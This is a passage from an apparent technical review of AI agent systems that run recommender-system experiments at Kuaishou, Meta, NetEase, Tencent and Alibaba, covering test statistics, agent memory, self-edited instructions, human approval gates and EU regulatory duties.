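"Extend" gives a candidate a second chance to reach significance. If the agent used the ordinary 5% threshold both times, the false-positive rate would rise to about 8%, and *AgentX* describes no correction for this.

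The guardrail check in *AgentX*, which the paper calls a "veto", blocks a change outright only if the harm is severe. If the harm is moderate, a person reviews the change and may approve it if the benefit is large enough. The agent also combines several business goals into one estimate of long-term value, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. *AgentX* argues that rejecting a change whenever any single metric falls would discard too many good ideas because of noise. With ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The combined score avoids most of those false alarms, but it can hide real harm to one part of the business.

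One change to the main feed took two rounds of live testing. The agents wanted to give more weight to what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. They began with this score:

$$S_1=B_r(1+\beta P)$$

Here *B_r* is a base score for relevance, *P* measures the predicted behavior after watching, and *β* sets its weight. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, and the evaluation agent judged the result unreliable. It suspected that the formula was also promoting low-quality videos that bait people into sharing. The second version was

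$$S_2=B_d\bigl(1+\beta(u)\max(P-\tau,0)\bigr)$$

The new base score, *B_d*, favors watch time, and the weight *β(u)* depends on how active the user is. A video gets a bonus only if its *P* exceeds the threshold *τ*. For example, if the weight is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, a video with a *P* of 0.2 gets no bonus and one with a *P* of 0.8 gets a 25% bonus.

Watch time rose by 0.071%, and the user-experience guardrails remained stable. The second version is probably better, but the agents changed three things at once, so the result doesn't show that the threshold solved the problem. *AgentX* gives no confidence intervals for either round.

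### From 374 ideas to ten launchable changes

Over three weeks, AgentX worked on Kuaishou's main feed and on life services, a commercial part of the app.

| Stage | Main feed | Life services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Passed review | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Coded and tested live | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Qualified for full launch | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Most ideas failed before anyone wrote code. The reasons for the 268 rejections show how crowded a live system can be:

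| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Another experiment was already using the parameter | 64.7% |
| The system lacked the necessary user or item data | 14.5% |
| The idea broke a fixed rule or exceeded what the agent may change | 7.5% |
| A required switch was off | 6.4% |
| The idea duplicated a past or current experiment | 5.2% |
| The idea was weak or likely to harm a guardrail | 1.2% |
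| The change was impossible to implement | 0.6% |

*AgentX* estimates that resolving the parameter conflicts would recover about two-thirds of the lost ideas, and proposes checking for conflicts before the agents start brainstorming. This check would avoid wasted effort and steer the agents toward free parameters. But two experiments still could not use the same parameter at once, so many of the lost ideas would have to wait.

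Ten of the 100 changes tested on live users qualified for launch. If the other 90 had no effect and the agent used the usual two-sided 5% threshold, a similar batch would contain, on average, about two more changes that had no effect but passed by chance. Some of the ten may therefore be false positives, though the minimum effect size and the guardrails would reduce their number.

The eight main-feed changes produced a cumulative gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app, an average of about 0.07% each. Adding up separate test results tends to overstate the total, because the agent selects changes that did well and because the effects of some changes may overlap. Kuaishou could check the total by comparing users who have all eight changes with users who have none. If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a gain of 0.561% would take only about 510,000 users in each group. The comparison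 could also run for months, whereas each change had at most three weeks of live data in the study.

In the separate study of models built from published papers, two of the five candidates with positive live results passed launch review. Together they raised live-stream viewing time by 0.865%.

### CORAL's continuous adjustments

The systems at YouTube and Kuaishou test a change and then decide whether to launch it. *CORAL* (2026) describes a Meta system that instead adjusts a live recommender every few days, without rewriting the ranking model. In one deployment, it divides a fixed retrieval budget among sources of candidate videos. In another, it decides how much computing power to use for each group of users.

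Each cycle has the same steps:

1. Software measures the engagement and cost of each source or user group.
2. A language model reads these figures, along with its recent decisions and their estimated effects.
3. The model proposes adjustments within set ranges.
4. If the proposal exceeds the budget, an optimizer replaces it with the nearest one that fits.
5. The new settings go live, and their measured effects inform the next cycle.

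For example, suppose three sources may supply 1,000 videos in total, and the agent asks for 520, 330 and 240, which is 90 too many. If the optimizer measures distance in numbers of videos, it removes 30 from each source and allows 490, 300 and 210. The agent can still make a poor choice, but it can't exceed the 1,000-video limit.

The retrieval agent improved through three rounds, each with its own A/B test. Its first proposal slightly increased watch time. In the second round, it moved the budget too aggressively and produced no measurable benefit. After several more cycles, it found a setting that raised video-viewing sessions by 0.16% and total watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. Separate settings for different groups then raised sessions by 0.23% among new users with little history. For these users, the agent relied more on sources that use a video's content.

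On the other service, the agent saved millions of dollars a year in computing capacity in its first round. It then applied the same change to more groups of users, which increased the savings by 44% without a statistically significant change in engagement.

Continuous adjustment suits settings like these because the best choice changes as people's interests and the available content change. Engineers seldom revisit them, but the agent can respond to these changes within days. It can also maintain separate settings for many groups, which would take engineers weeks of repeated tests.

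The frequent changes make it harder to learn which decision caused which result. For computing capacity, CORAL compares each group's engagement and cost before and after the agent's last decision. If the agent gives a group more computing power on Thursday and engagement rises by 3% over the next three days, the weekend may be the reason. A control group with fixed settings would help. If its engagement rose by 2.8% over the same days, the decision would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the increase. Delayed effects are harder to trace because harm that appears after a month could come from any of the last ten decisions.

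Small losses can also accumulate. If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a 0.02% loss from one adjustment would take 400 million users per arm, so a test could easily miss it. Ten such losses would total 0.2%, which the company could detect with only four million users per arm by comparing the latest settings with the original ones. If it compares each new setting only with the previous one, it may never notice the decline. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem at NetEase, which they call the "KEEP ratchet". AutoLR accepts a change because of noise, the change becomes part of the baseline, and later experiments appear to show progress that cannot be reproduced.

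### Undoing a launch

A change that went through a separate test is relatively easy to reverse. AgentX puts new ranking behavior behind a switch, so turning the switch off restores the old rule for the next request. A company can also return to an earlier ranking model if it has kept the weights and the software that serves them.

Restoring the previous code does not undo every effect of a change. If a faulty rule promoted sensational videos for a month, some users may have left, the logs contain a month of reactions to those videos, and models that train continuously have already learned from them. Engineers may have to exclude that period from the training data or retrain from an earlier version.

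With CORAL, resetting a budget is simple because the system stores its recent settings, and the fixed ranges limit how far any one decision can go. Choosing which setting to restore is harder. The setting from two months ago may not suit the current videos or users, and last week's may already contain the mistake. A company could keep one well-tested configuration as a fallback and leave a small group of users on it, so that engineers always know how it currently performs. People still supervise CORAL, and the paper identifies stronger automatic guardrails as a next step.

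## Recording results and improving the agent itself

A language model can use the results of earlier experiments only if the harness saves them and puts them in a later prompt. Most of the production systems therefore keep a record of each round, and several also let agents rewrite their own instructions. Both practices can prevent wasted experiments, but a mistake in the record or the instructions affects every later experiment that uses them.

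### A-MLE's shared record

Every A-MLE session at Meta ends with a proposal or a documented null result. Gao and colleagues save these outcomes as text files under version control, the system programmers use to track changes to code. Some files cover techniques and others cover models. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Self-supervised pretraining |
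| Eligible models | Conversion models with long user histories |
| Track record | Model A: significant gain, passed review. Model B: no significant gain |

At the start of a session, the agent compares the target model with the eligibility conditions and lists techniques that have worked on similar models. At the end, it adds the new outcome to the track record as a commit, which engineers can review like any other code change. If an entry turns out to be wrong, they can revert it and use the dates to find sessions that may have relied on it.

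This record supports the transfers between models that gave A-MLE its best results, but Gao and colleagues did not test the agent without the record, so its contribution is unknown.

### Turning failures into usable knowledge

Ninety of the 100 changes that AgentX tested on live users did not qualify for launch. AgentX stores each failure with its cause, ranking stage, business objective, affected users or content, and type of change. For example, if boosting certain videos for infrequent users hurt retention, AgentX treats the same combination as high-risk in later rounds.

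The cause of a failure matters because some failures provide little evidence about the idea itself. The left column lists AgentX's categories, and the right column gives a suggested interpretation of each for a later agent.

| Recorded cause | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| No significant effect | The effect is small, or the test had too few users |
| Harm to a guardrail | Avoid the idea or redesign it |
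| Mismatched test groups | Repeat the test |
| Problem in the implementation | Fix the code and repeat the test |
| Wrong business context | The idea may work elsewhere |

A test with the usual 80% power misses one in five real improvements of the size it was designed to detect. An agent that never retried a failed idea would lose all of these. Requiring two independent failures before abandoning an idea would reduce the loss from 20% to 4% of such improvements.

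AgentX has a similar rule for lessons from its offline model research. A lesson needs support from at least two independent runs, and then a reviewing agent tries to disprove its explanation. AgentX passes surviving lessons to later rounds, adds a warning to disputed ones and permanently excludes disproved ones. It also keeps every training result in a log that agents can add to but not overwrite, so engineers can rebuild the lessons from the original evidence.

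AgentX can also rule out everything a paper proposes. When it reproduced the RankUp method, the best AUC was 0.0203 below the baseline, and the training logs were inconsistent with the paper's premise. AgentX then excluded all of RankUp's components from further tests. In AgentX's tests on four public datasets, however, RankUp raised AUC on three. The exclusion may be right for Kuaishou's production model, but it would be wrong to record that RankUp doesn't work in general.

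Google's AgenticRecTune relies more directly on A/B results. Wu and colleagues describe one agent that looks for patterns in past tests and another that turns them into written rules and narrows the range of settings that later proposals may use. This reduces the number of live tests needed, but if a good setting tests poorly by chance and the new range excludes it, later tests can't correct the mistake.

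### How AgentX revises its own instructions

AgentX also learns from its agents' mistakes, such as ignoring a limit that the user set. Its method, Semantic-Gradient-based Prompt Optimization (SGPO), edits one agent's instructions, validation rules, output format or rules for using tools. The language model, the tools and the other agents stay the same. Each round has six steps:

1. **Sample past work.** SGPO selects a few traces, which are records of what the agent did. One setup used five.
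2. **Write a rubric.** It extracts the requirements from the user's first request and later messages, which often reveal what the agent missed.
3. **Diagnose the failure.** An evaluating agent explains what went wrong. *AgentX* calls this explanation a "semantic gradient", by analogy with the slope that guides ordinary training, but it is text and not a number.
4. **Edit the instructions.** Another agent proposes a specific change.
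5. **Replay.** A language model turns past requests into standalone tasks, ten in the same setup. AgentX does each task with the old and the new instructions, and an evaluator scores both.
6. **Accept or reject.** SGPO applies this rule:

$$h_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}h' & \text{if } J(h')-J(h)>\epsilon \text{ and the edit is safe}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the old set of instructions, *h′* is the edited one, *J* is the replay score and *ε* is the minimum improvement. A safe edit keeps the output format compatible and preserves the limits on tools and the requirements for human review. SGPO saves rejected edits, with an explanation, for later rounds.

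Suppose several users had to remind the idea-generating agent not to change the number of ads. The evaluator might conclude that the agent starts proposing ideas before it has listed the constraints. The new instructions would then require it to restate the task first, which was the first edit in this five-round run:

| Round | New requirement | Replay score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate the goal, scope, constraints and missing information | 3.76 |
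| 2 | Cite evidence and mark where it is unavailable | 3.89 |
| 3 | Explain each idea's causal logic, implementation, checks and risks | 4.53 |
| 4 | Separate new ideas from duplicates and record rejections | 4.87 |
| 5 | Rank the ideas and specify how to code and evaluate them | 4.90 |

SGPO creates new tasks and rubrics each round, so some of the rise in the score may come from easier tests. Only the comparison of old and new instructions within a round is controlled. The score also measures how well the agent writes proposals, not whether the ideas succeed with users.

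Ten tasks are too few to detect a small improvement. If the difference between two runs of the same task has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over ten tasks has a standard error of 0.16. *AgentX* describes accepting an edit if the average difference is above zero. A useless edit would pass that test about half the time, compared with about 3% of the time if the threshold were 0.3.

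The coding agent gets a more objective test, based on code changes that Kuaishou's engineers have written and merged. The agent receives the requirements and the code from before the change, and the evaluator compares its work with the engineers' version. To pass, the agent must score at least 4 out of 5 both overall and for the correctness of the main logic. On one complex module, repeated edits to the instructions raised the score from 2.60 to 4.90. In another case, the evaluator misdiagnosed a failure, and the resulting edit, of the kind replay is meant to block, lowered the score from 3.67 to 1.80.

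### Edits tuned to the replay tasks

SGPO draws its replay tasks from the same pool of past work that prompts the edits, so an edit can do well on replay without helping on new tasks.

*RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study at Kuaishou, tested a revised method on 30 tasks held out of the search. The number of completed tasks rose from 18 (60%) to 24 (80%), and average quality rose from 3.77 to 4.14. This is better evidence that edited instructions can help with new requests, although 30 tasks is still a small test.

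Yang and colleagues describe a successor to AgentX that applies similar precautions to its own repairs. It groups recurring failures and has an agent fix the tool or instruction responsible. In one case, a missing software library had stopped training, but the system had attributed the failure to the model's code. After the repair, the system classified such failures as infrastructure faults and retried the job.

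The repair agent cannot change the evidence or the acceptance rules. To test a repaired tool, the system replays archived failures and cases that the old version handled correctly. To test a revised instruction, it generates new outputs with both versions, including on cases the repair agent has not seen, and runs the old version several times to measure random variation. A person must approve either kind of repair before it goes into production.

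The published test of an earlier instruction edit was weaker because failures on the 40 test inputs had informed the edit. The share of plans that passed the structural checks on those inputs rose from 37.5% to 95.0%.

### Three weeks of change at Kuaishou

AgentX's weekly output rose quickly during its three-week deployment:

| | First week | Third week |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent experiments | 15 | 60 |
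| Ideas that passed review | 15% | 45% |
| Launchable changes | 2 | 5 |

*AgentX* attributes the increase to better skills, a growing list of known pitfalls and improved templates for dry runs. But the share of experiments that produced launchable changes fell from 13% to 8%, so the extra launches came from running more experiments. The numbers are small, and some launches in the third week may have come from earlier experiments.

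The deployment also had no comparison group. Engineers may have become better at using AgentX, or fixed faults that had slowed the first week. Kuaishou ran three AgentX workers, so it could have kept one worker's instructions and records unchanged to separate these effects from those of the updates.

### EvoRec's two tracks

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the e-commerce company Alibaba that improves both a recommender and its own research methods. In each round, a research agent proposes a change to the recommender, and a coding agent implements it and trains the model. Every five rounds, an agent called the Skill Evolver studies the recent results and writes reusable methods, or skills. A fourth agent coordinates the work.

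Each skill includes the conditions for using it and links to the experiments that support it. Skill #12, for example, applies when the model's recall (the share of chosen items that it finds) has not improved for at least three rounds. Under this skill, the agent trains the model to distinguish the items people chose from popular items they did not choose, instead of from random items. In round 27, this raised recall by 2.31%, the largest gain in the 50-round run.

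Mu and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure their contribution, using data from a Southeast Asian shopping platform with 14.7 million users.

| Version | Recall | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRec | 0.0571 | 4.4% |
| No outside research | 0.0562 | 2.7% |
| Skills never updated | 0.0559 | 2.2% |
| No memory of past experiments | 0.0551 | 0.7% |

Updating the skills accounts for about half of the gain. Memory appears to matter more, but the Skill Evolver learns from that memory, so removing it probably weakens the skills as well. Mu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the small differences between versions could be due to chance. The paper's recall labels also seem to be wrong, because its table shows lower recall in the top ten than in the top five, which is impossible. However, the four versions rank in the same order on every metric.

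In a seven-day live test, the final model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click-through rate by 1.02%. This result supports the model but does not show how much the skills contributed.

When EvoRec produces a new skill, it checks whether the skill resembles an existing one. If so, it revises the existing skill, and otherwise it adds the new one. This limits duplicates, but Mu and colleagues describe no test that a skill must pass before EvoRec uses it, so a false lesson can still enter the library.

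EvoRec can also record a false failure. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TGR-EvoDAG* that EvoRec keeps only the best variant from each round. Their system, built at Tencent, works on recommenders that engineers train in stages, where improving an early stage can lower the score until the later stages adapt. The system marks such a change as needing adaptation and adjusts the later stages before deciding whether to reject it.

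### How wrong lessons accumulate

An agent that repeatedly rewrites its lessons can make them worse, even when the original evidence is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle and had the correct solutions throughout. After ten passes, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. Writing the lessons from all the solutions at once caused no such decline. The rewritten lessons often combined unrelated cases or left out the conditions under which they applied.

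Newer models had the same problem on a larger set of puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. Keeping the original records often worked about as well as distilling them into lessons, which supports AgentX's decision to keep a permanent log.

Kuaishou's A/B Agent showed no such decline. Jiang and colleagues report that its lead over the language model GLM-5.1 rose from 2.93 to 3.16 points as its average number of stored experiences grew from 70 to 576. The tasks also changed over that period, so the larger memory may not explain the improvement.

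A false lesson can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this "error reproduction". Suppose an unlucky run leads an agent improving a ranking model to record that wider layers don't help. The agent stops testing them, and after 50 more rounds its history contains no success with wider layers. An agent that summarizes this history may then repeat the false lesson.

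Linking lessons to their evidence prevents only some of the failures that memory causes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studied tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52% of these failures, the agent had followed a stored item, which was usually wrong. Linking lessons to evidence reduced the rate of memory-caused failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) concludes that some errors will often enter memory even when people inspect the agent's work.

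### Lessons that outlast their baseline

A correct lesson can become wrong when the production model changes. Suppose a model uses the Adagrad optimizer, and an agent learns that large batches hurt the model's training. If engineers switch to RMSprop, as YouTube did, that may no longer be true.

Yang and colleagues save the baseline version and evaluation conditions with every result. At NetEase, Zhang and colleagues let each record include its date, scope, origin and strength of evidence. An agent can use these labels to recognize an old lesson, but it needs a new experiment to find out whether the lesson still applies.

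Rules for avoiding failed ideas make agents less likely to retest them when the baseline changes. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that stop exploring categories of ideas that have consistently failed on a model, and AgentX never reuses a disproved lesson. A team could reserve 5% of its experiments for retesting rejected ideas on the current baseline.

*KARMA* (2026) studies advertising agents using merchant data from the shopping site AliExpress. Its system validates changes to the agents' rules and can restore earlier versions, but its results show that reused rules still need testing in each new product area.

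### What "self-evolving" means here

These systems improve the text and software around a language model. None of the methods in this table retrains the language model's weights.

| System | What changes | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| A-MLE | Records of techniques and models | Engineers can review each commit |
| AgentX, research lessons | Lessons from training runs | Two independent runs and an attempt to disprove the lesson |
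| AgentX, SGPO | One agent's instructions and rules | Paired replay and a safety check |
| AgentX's successor | Tools, instructions and memories | Tests of tools and instructions; human approval for all three |
| EvoRec | Skills | Comparison with existing skills |
| AgenticRecTune | Rules and allowed settings | Automatic update, which engineers can inspect |

*AgentX* mentions updates to the underlying language model in its conclusion, but SGPO keeps that model fixed and edits its instructions instead. Engineers can therefore read and undo changes, which would be much harder if the system altered billions of weights. However, edited instructions can't give the model abilities it lacks, and instructions tuned for one model may not suit its replacement, as Meta's tests of A-MLE's prompts showed.

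## What people approve, and what they can still check

All of these companies leave some decisions to people, but the decisions differ.

| System | What a person decides | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The initial research idea; whether the final metrics are good enough | Chooses candidates, trains them and tests them on live users |
| REA (Meta) | Access, the plan, the budget and final approval | Runs, repairs and drops jobs within agreed limits |
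| A-MLE (Meta) | Whether to continue after each of four stages | Works through each stage |
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Which ideas to build; whether to accept moderate harm to a guardrail | Writes the code, runs the live test and analyzes it |
| MLE Agents (Meta) | The objective, the search direction and the final model | Chooses, runs and judges individual experiments |
| AutoLR (NetEase) | The evaluation rules; which candidates get a live test; which go to all users | Does everything from the literature search to offline evaluation |
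| RecSys Factory (Tencent) | Fixes for failed training runs, new models and business settings | Makes small choices inside fixed pipelines |

Meta says humans oversee REA at "key strategic decision points". A-MLE has the most formal oversight process. An engineer approves or replaces the agent's hypothesis, then confirms the planned experiments and computing budget. After training, the engineer checks the results and statistics before the agent writes a proposal, then revises the proposal and sends it through Meta's normal review. Gao and colleagues argue that these checks limit the damage from any one bad decision, because an engineer can catch invented code before an expensive training run and a faulty evaluation before it becomes a recommendation.

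The timing of checkpoints matters more than their number. At YouTube, people review the final metrics after the agent has shown its candidates to users. At Kuaishou, a person approves an idea before there is any code to inspect. NetEase's engineers see the finished code and its offline results before any user is affected.

### AutoLR: automation up to the launch review

AutoLR, short for Auto Launch Review, prepares candidates for the review but does not conduct it. Language models propose changes, ordinary code controls training, measurement and the project's saved state, and people control what reaches users. Zhang and colleagues eventually want to automate live tests and rollout too.

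Each proposal goes through these steps:

1. Several language-model agents, each with a specialty such as loss design or DASHEN's game communities, read the same briefing. They write proposals without seeing one another's, so the first idea doesn't influence the rest.
2. The agents merge similar ideas, identify real disagreements and strengthen competing proposals before rejecting any.
3. Other agents look for unsupported assumptions and practical obstacles. The original specialist can reply with evidence.
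4. A coordinator writes up the surviving ideas. Each one names the code it may change, the metrics it must protect and the signs that would show it is working.
5. Ordinary code makes a varied shortlist, the agents rank it, and the top idea goes forward if its score is high enough.
6. A coding agent edits only the named code, and fixed software trains and evaluates the model.

The score in step 5 draws partly on how often similar ideas have worked:

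$$\hat p=\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{attempts}+2}$$

The score adds one to an approach's successes and two to its attempts, which keeps a single lucky result from outranking a longer record. An approach that succeeded in its only attempt gets 2/3, or 67%, while one that succeeded in eight of ten gets 9/12, or 75%.

After evaluation, the software assigns each candidate one of three outcomes. The last two columns show the share of completed evaluations that ended in each outcome, for DASHEN's standard feed and its immersive-video feed.

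| Outcome | Condition | What happens | Standard | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Large enough gain, no protected metric harmed | Becomes the baseline for later experiments | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| PACK | Smaller gain, no protected metric harmed | Saved without changing the baseline | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| DISCARD | Too little gain, or harm to a protected metric | Rejected | Most others | Most others |

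KEEP is the weak point because a candidate can become the new baseline after a single run. The software could raise the threshold when results were noisy, but this feature was off during the study period. Zhang and colleagues could not recover every threshold the system used, so they applied a common threshold of 0.001 to the old records. In the standard feed, 4.7% of candidates passed. If random variation in the measured gain had a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 4.8% of candidates with no real gain would pass. The actual variation is unknown, so the offline record alone can't show how many of the accepted gains were real.

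Zhang and colleagues recommend a second run before any change to the baseline, with PACK as the fallback when nobody has measured the noise. They point out that false gains mainly waste experiments, because people still decide what goes live. This is a good argument for the two human gates, but engineers who choose candidates by their offline scores may also waste live tests.

AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations across the two feeds, and nine launch reviews showed improvements in live tests. Total time spent on content rose by 1.01–1.73% in eight of the nine, and the share of users who viewed content rose by 0.34–2.06% in six. Zhang and colleagues add up the gains in time spent to get 10.83% but warn that this sum is not an estimate of the combined effect. They give no confidence intervals and do not report how many candidates failed live tests.

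The records also don't reliably link each launched change to its offline experiment, so NetEase can't calculate how often a good offline score led to a good live result. This is what an engineer most needs to know when choosing the next candidate.

*Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (Gligorijevic, 2026) describes a system with a similar division of work. Agents propose which inputs each ranking model should use, and deterministic tools run and verify the experiments. The resulting models lowered normalized entropy by an average of 0.31% and raised a primary online metric by 0.20%, so agents can produce useful gains without controlling their own evaluation.

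### RecSys Factory: judgment at fixed points

Tencent's RecSys Factory gives the agent less freedom. Ao and colleagues want an agent that can interpret unusual requests, behaves predictably in production and saves time. They argue that these aims compete for the same engineering and review hours. Setting up a new business line takes about three to six person-months, and keeping its pipelines running takes 40–80 hours of review a month, or a quarter to half of one person's time.

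They compromise by fixing the order of the work in advance and using the language model only at set decision points. When a training job fails, for example, the model reads excerpts from two logs, diagnoses the problem and suggests new settings. An operator receives a card in the company's chat app with the diagnosis, the suggested settings and the number of previous attempts. The operator can approve the suggestion, reject it or upload different settings. If the model's stated confidence is below 0.4, the approve button is disabled and the operator has to write the settings.

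That last rule helps only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy, and Ao and colleagues have not yet measured how often its diagnoses are right.

Tencent requires human approval even when the model is confident, for two reasons. First, some diagnoses made technical sense but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see, and operators made some decisions for reasons nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Second, training jobs change shared systems, so Tencent needs a record of who approved what and when, in case a change later causes an incident.

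The platform ran for 78 days on three business lines, and the agent and the operators did different work on each:

- **Telecom recommendations.** The agent identified nine groups of users for whom the new model would probably earn less than the old rules, and the operator switched them back. The 14–45% gain reported for these groups is an estimate of the benefit from turning the model off.
- **Ranking offers after a payment.** Operators changed the weights of individual offers about 920 times in 30 days. Using 8.44 million requests from one day, the agent predicted that four changes would each raise an offer's daily revenue by 18–47%. The operator adopted three, and revenue over the next 14 days moved in the predicted direction.
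- **Finding likely fund buyers.** Before training, the agent checked nine data tables and found three faults, including an empty January section in the payment history. Training would have finished without an error and produced a bad model.

These examples support using agents to gather evidence for a person's decision, but the approval cards have had little testing. In the pilot, two test accounts made 16 runs, nine of which finished successfully. The pilot was too small to show how often operators approve suggestions or whether they catch bad ones. Ao and colleagues describe their quality checks, such as code review for sensitive changes, as team conventions that the software does not enforce, so a busy team can skip them. AutoLR's protected-metric check, by contrast, runs every time.

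NOVA, the other Tencent system, handles simpler changes automatically and works with people as a copilot on complex ones, according to Ao and colleagues. This saves review time if the system classifies changes correctly, but a one-line change to a reward can matter more to users than a complicated new layer.

### What a reviewer needs to catch a mistake

A reviewer who sees only a summary and a positive score mostly has to trust the agent. Each item below lets the reviewer see a different kind of mistake.

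| Evidence | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact code change | An edit outside the agreed scope, or code that does something other than the summary claims |
| Repeat runs on new data | A gain that came from luck |
| Results for each important segment | Harm to a small group, hidden by a better average |
| A full list of attempts, including failures | A winner chosen from many useless candidates |
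| A tested way to restore the old version | A change that the team can't quickly undo |

Reviewers need the list of attempts to correct for the number of ideas the agent tried, but the list is easy to leave out because it seems to cover work that no longer matters.

The proposal's rollback plan should also specify which version to restore, how long restoring it takes, and what result would trigger the rollback. Someone should test the procedure before launch.

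Gao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that A-MLE's proposals passed review at Meta at a much higher rate than those in their comparison group. Reviewers credited better statistical analysis, clearer records of negative results and breakdowns by segment.

A higher acceptance rate could mean that the changes were better, or that the agent was better at writing proposals. A company could find out which by comparing the live results of accepted proposals from agents and from engineers.

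### Meta's Ads Serving Efficiency Agent

Preparing good evidence takes time, and agents at Meta now find possible changes faster than engineers can check them. Meta's post *From Domain Expertise to AI Agents* (December 7, 2026), summarized in EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agent helps meet ads system efficiency target* (2026), describes its Ads Serving Efficiency Agent (ASEA). ASEA looks for wasted capacity on the servers that run Meta's ads models, and it doesn't change what a ranking model predicts.

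Rupture Brief Tech's *Meta Says Its ASEA Agent Contributed to About Two-Thirds of an Ads* (2026) describes the system's three layers. The first collects data on server capacity, load tests and traffic in one place. The second contains engineers' written rules for interpreting that data, including when not to act. For example, a server with idle processors may still have no spare capacity if its memory can't deliver data any faster. The third layer ranks the possible savings and sends each one to a specialist agent.

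One specialist agent adjusts the utilization level at which Meta adds more servers. Suppose that level is 50%, but load tests show that the servers still respond quickly at 80%. Raising it to 65% would let Meta handle the same peak traffic with 23% fewer servers and leave a margin below 80%. The agent drafts a change only if the load tests support it and the safety checks pass.

Another specialist agent looks for unused copies of models. A copy counts as unused only if two independent monitoring systems show no traffic and its servers have been almost idle for several weeks. The agent skips recently created deployments because they may not be in use yet. The owner must approve every removal.

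ASEA also helped one team launch a ranking model that needed about twice as much computing power per request as its predecessor. The agent found that the model was using less than 25% of the time allowed for a response. Engineers used some of the spare time to process requests in larger groups, and they cut the delay before releasing unneeded servers from six hours to one. Together, these changes halved the capacity the new model needed, so it ran on roughly the same hardware as the old one.

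In its first four months, ASEA contributed to about two-thirds of the efficiency target for Meta's ads servers. Meta does not disclose the size of the target, or how many proposals engineers rejected or later reversed, so readers can infer little about the agent's accuracy from this result.

An engineer approves every proposal, which then goes first to a small part of the system in a canary release. Engineers choose where to run these releases, watch them and reverse them by hand. Several engineers can test conflicting changes on the same servers without knowing it. Meta identifies this manual work as the bottleneck: "Agents find efficiencies faster than we can prove them safe."

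Meta is building a staged validation system to take over much of the manual work. It will be independent of the agent that proposes a change and will expand a release only after the change meets criteria set in advance. Operators will be able to stop all releases at once, and engineers will keep final approval. Meta has given no completion date.

Automated stages suit server changes because many faults, such as crashes and slow responses, appear within minutes or hours. The harm from changing what a recommender rewards may take months to appear. The same system could safely speed up server releases while giving people false confidence in recommender changes. The system would also make the criteria more important, since one badly chosen limit could let through hundreds of changes.

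### Reviewing three times as many changes

Agents are increasing the number of changes to Meta's ranking models too. According to EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026), agents let Meta's engineers handle three times as many model adaptations. In a post on its Capacity Efficiency Program, Meta (2026) reports that agents cut investigations of performance problems from hours to minutes. In both cases, agents reduce the work that comes before a decision, but not the time a person needs to check the result.

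The table shows how this could affect a team with 20 hours a week for review. All the figures are invented, and so is the assumption that a shorter review catches fewer faults.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per week | 20 | 60 |
| Time for each review | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Faulty proposals, at 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 50% |
| Faults missed per year | About 10 | About 78 |

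The number of proposals triples, but missed faults rise more than sevenfold because reviewers also have less time for each proposal. If the team kept its 60-minute reviews, the queue would grow by 40 proposals every week.

Even with enough time, people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reviewing code is a different task, but the finding is a reason to worry that reviewers will become less careful as agents become more reliable.

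In a small pilot and in conversations with future users, Ao and colleagues noticed that campaign managers seemed to treat the agent's diagnosis as authoritative, while algorithm engineers treated it as a hypothesis to edit. They present this as an impression to test, but it suggests that requiring approval may do little if the approver doesn't know enough to disagree.

None of the companies has published the share of faulty proposals that its reviewers catch. A team could measure this by occasionally adding a proposal with a known fault, such as a leaky input or a missing segment, to the review queue and blocking it from launch whatever the reviewer decides. With 50 such proposals a year and a true catch rate of 80%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, precise enough to detect a large decline in scrutiny.

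### What the law requires

Outside rules mostly regulate a platform's effects and records, whoever writes the code. The EU's Digital Services Act is the most detailed. Its strictest duties apply to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Articles | What it could mean for agents' changes |
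|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of a recommender and why some matter more than others | 27 | Update the explanation if an agent adds or reweights an important signal |
| Offer a feed that is not based on profiling | 38 | Check that a change doesn't bring personal data into that feed |
| Assess systemic risks every year, and before deploying features likely to have a critical impact on them | 34 | Decide which changes, or groups of changes, need an assessment before launch |
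| Reduce the risks identified, for example by testing and adapting algorithms | 35 | Include those risks in the agent's guardrails |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | 37 | Keep records that let an auditor reconstruct what changed |

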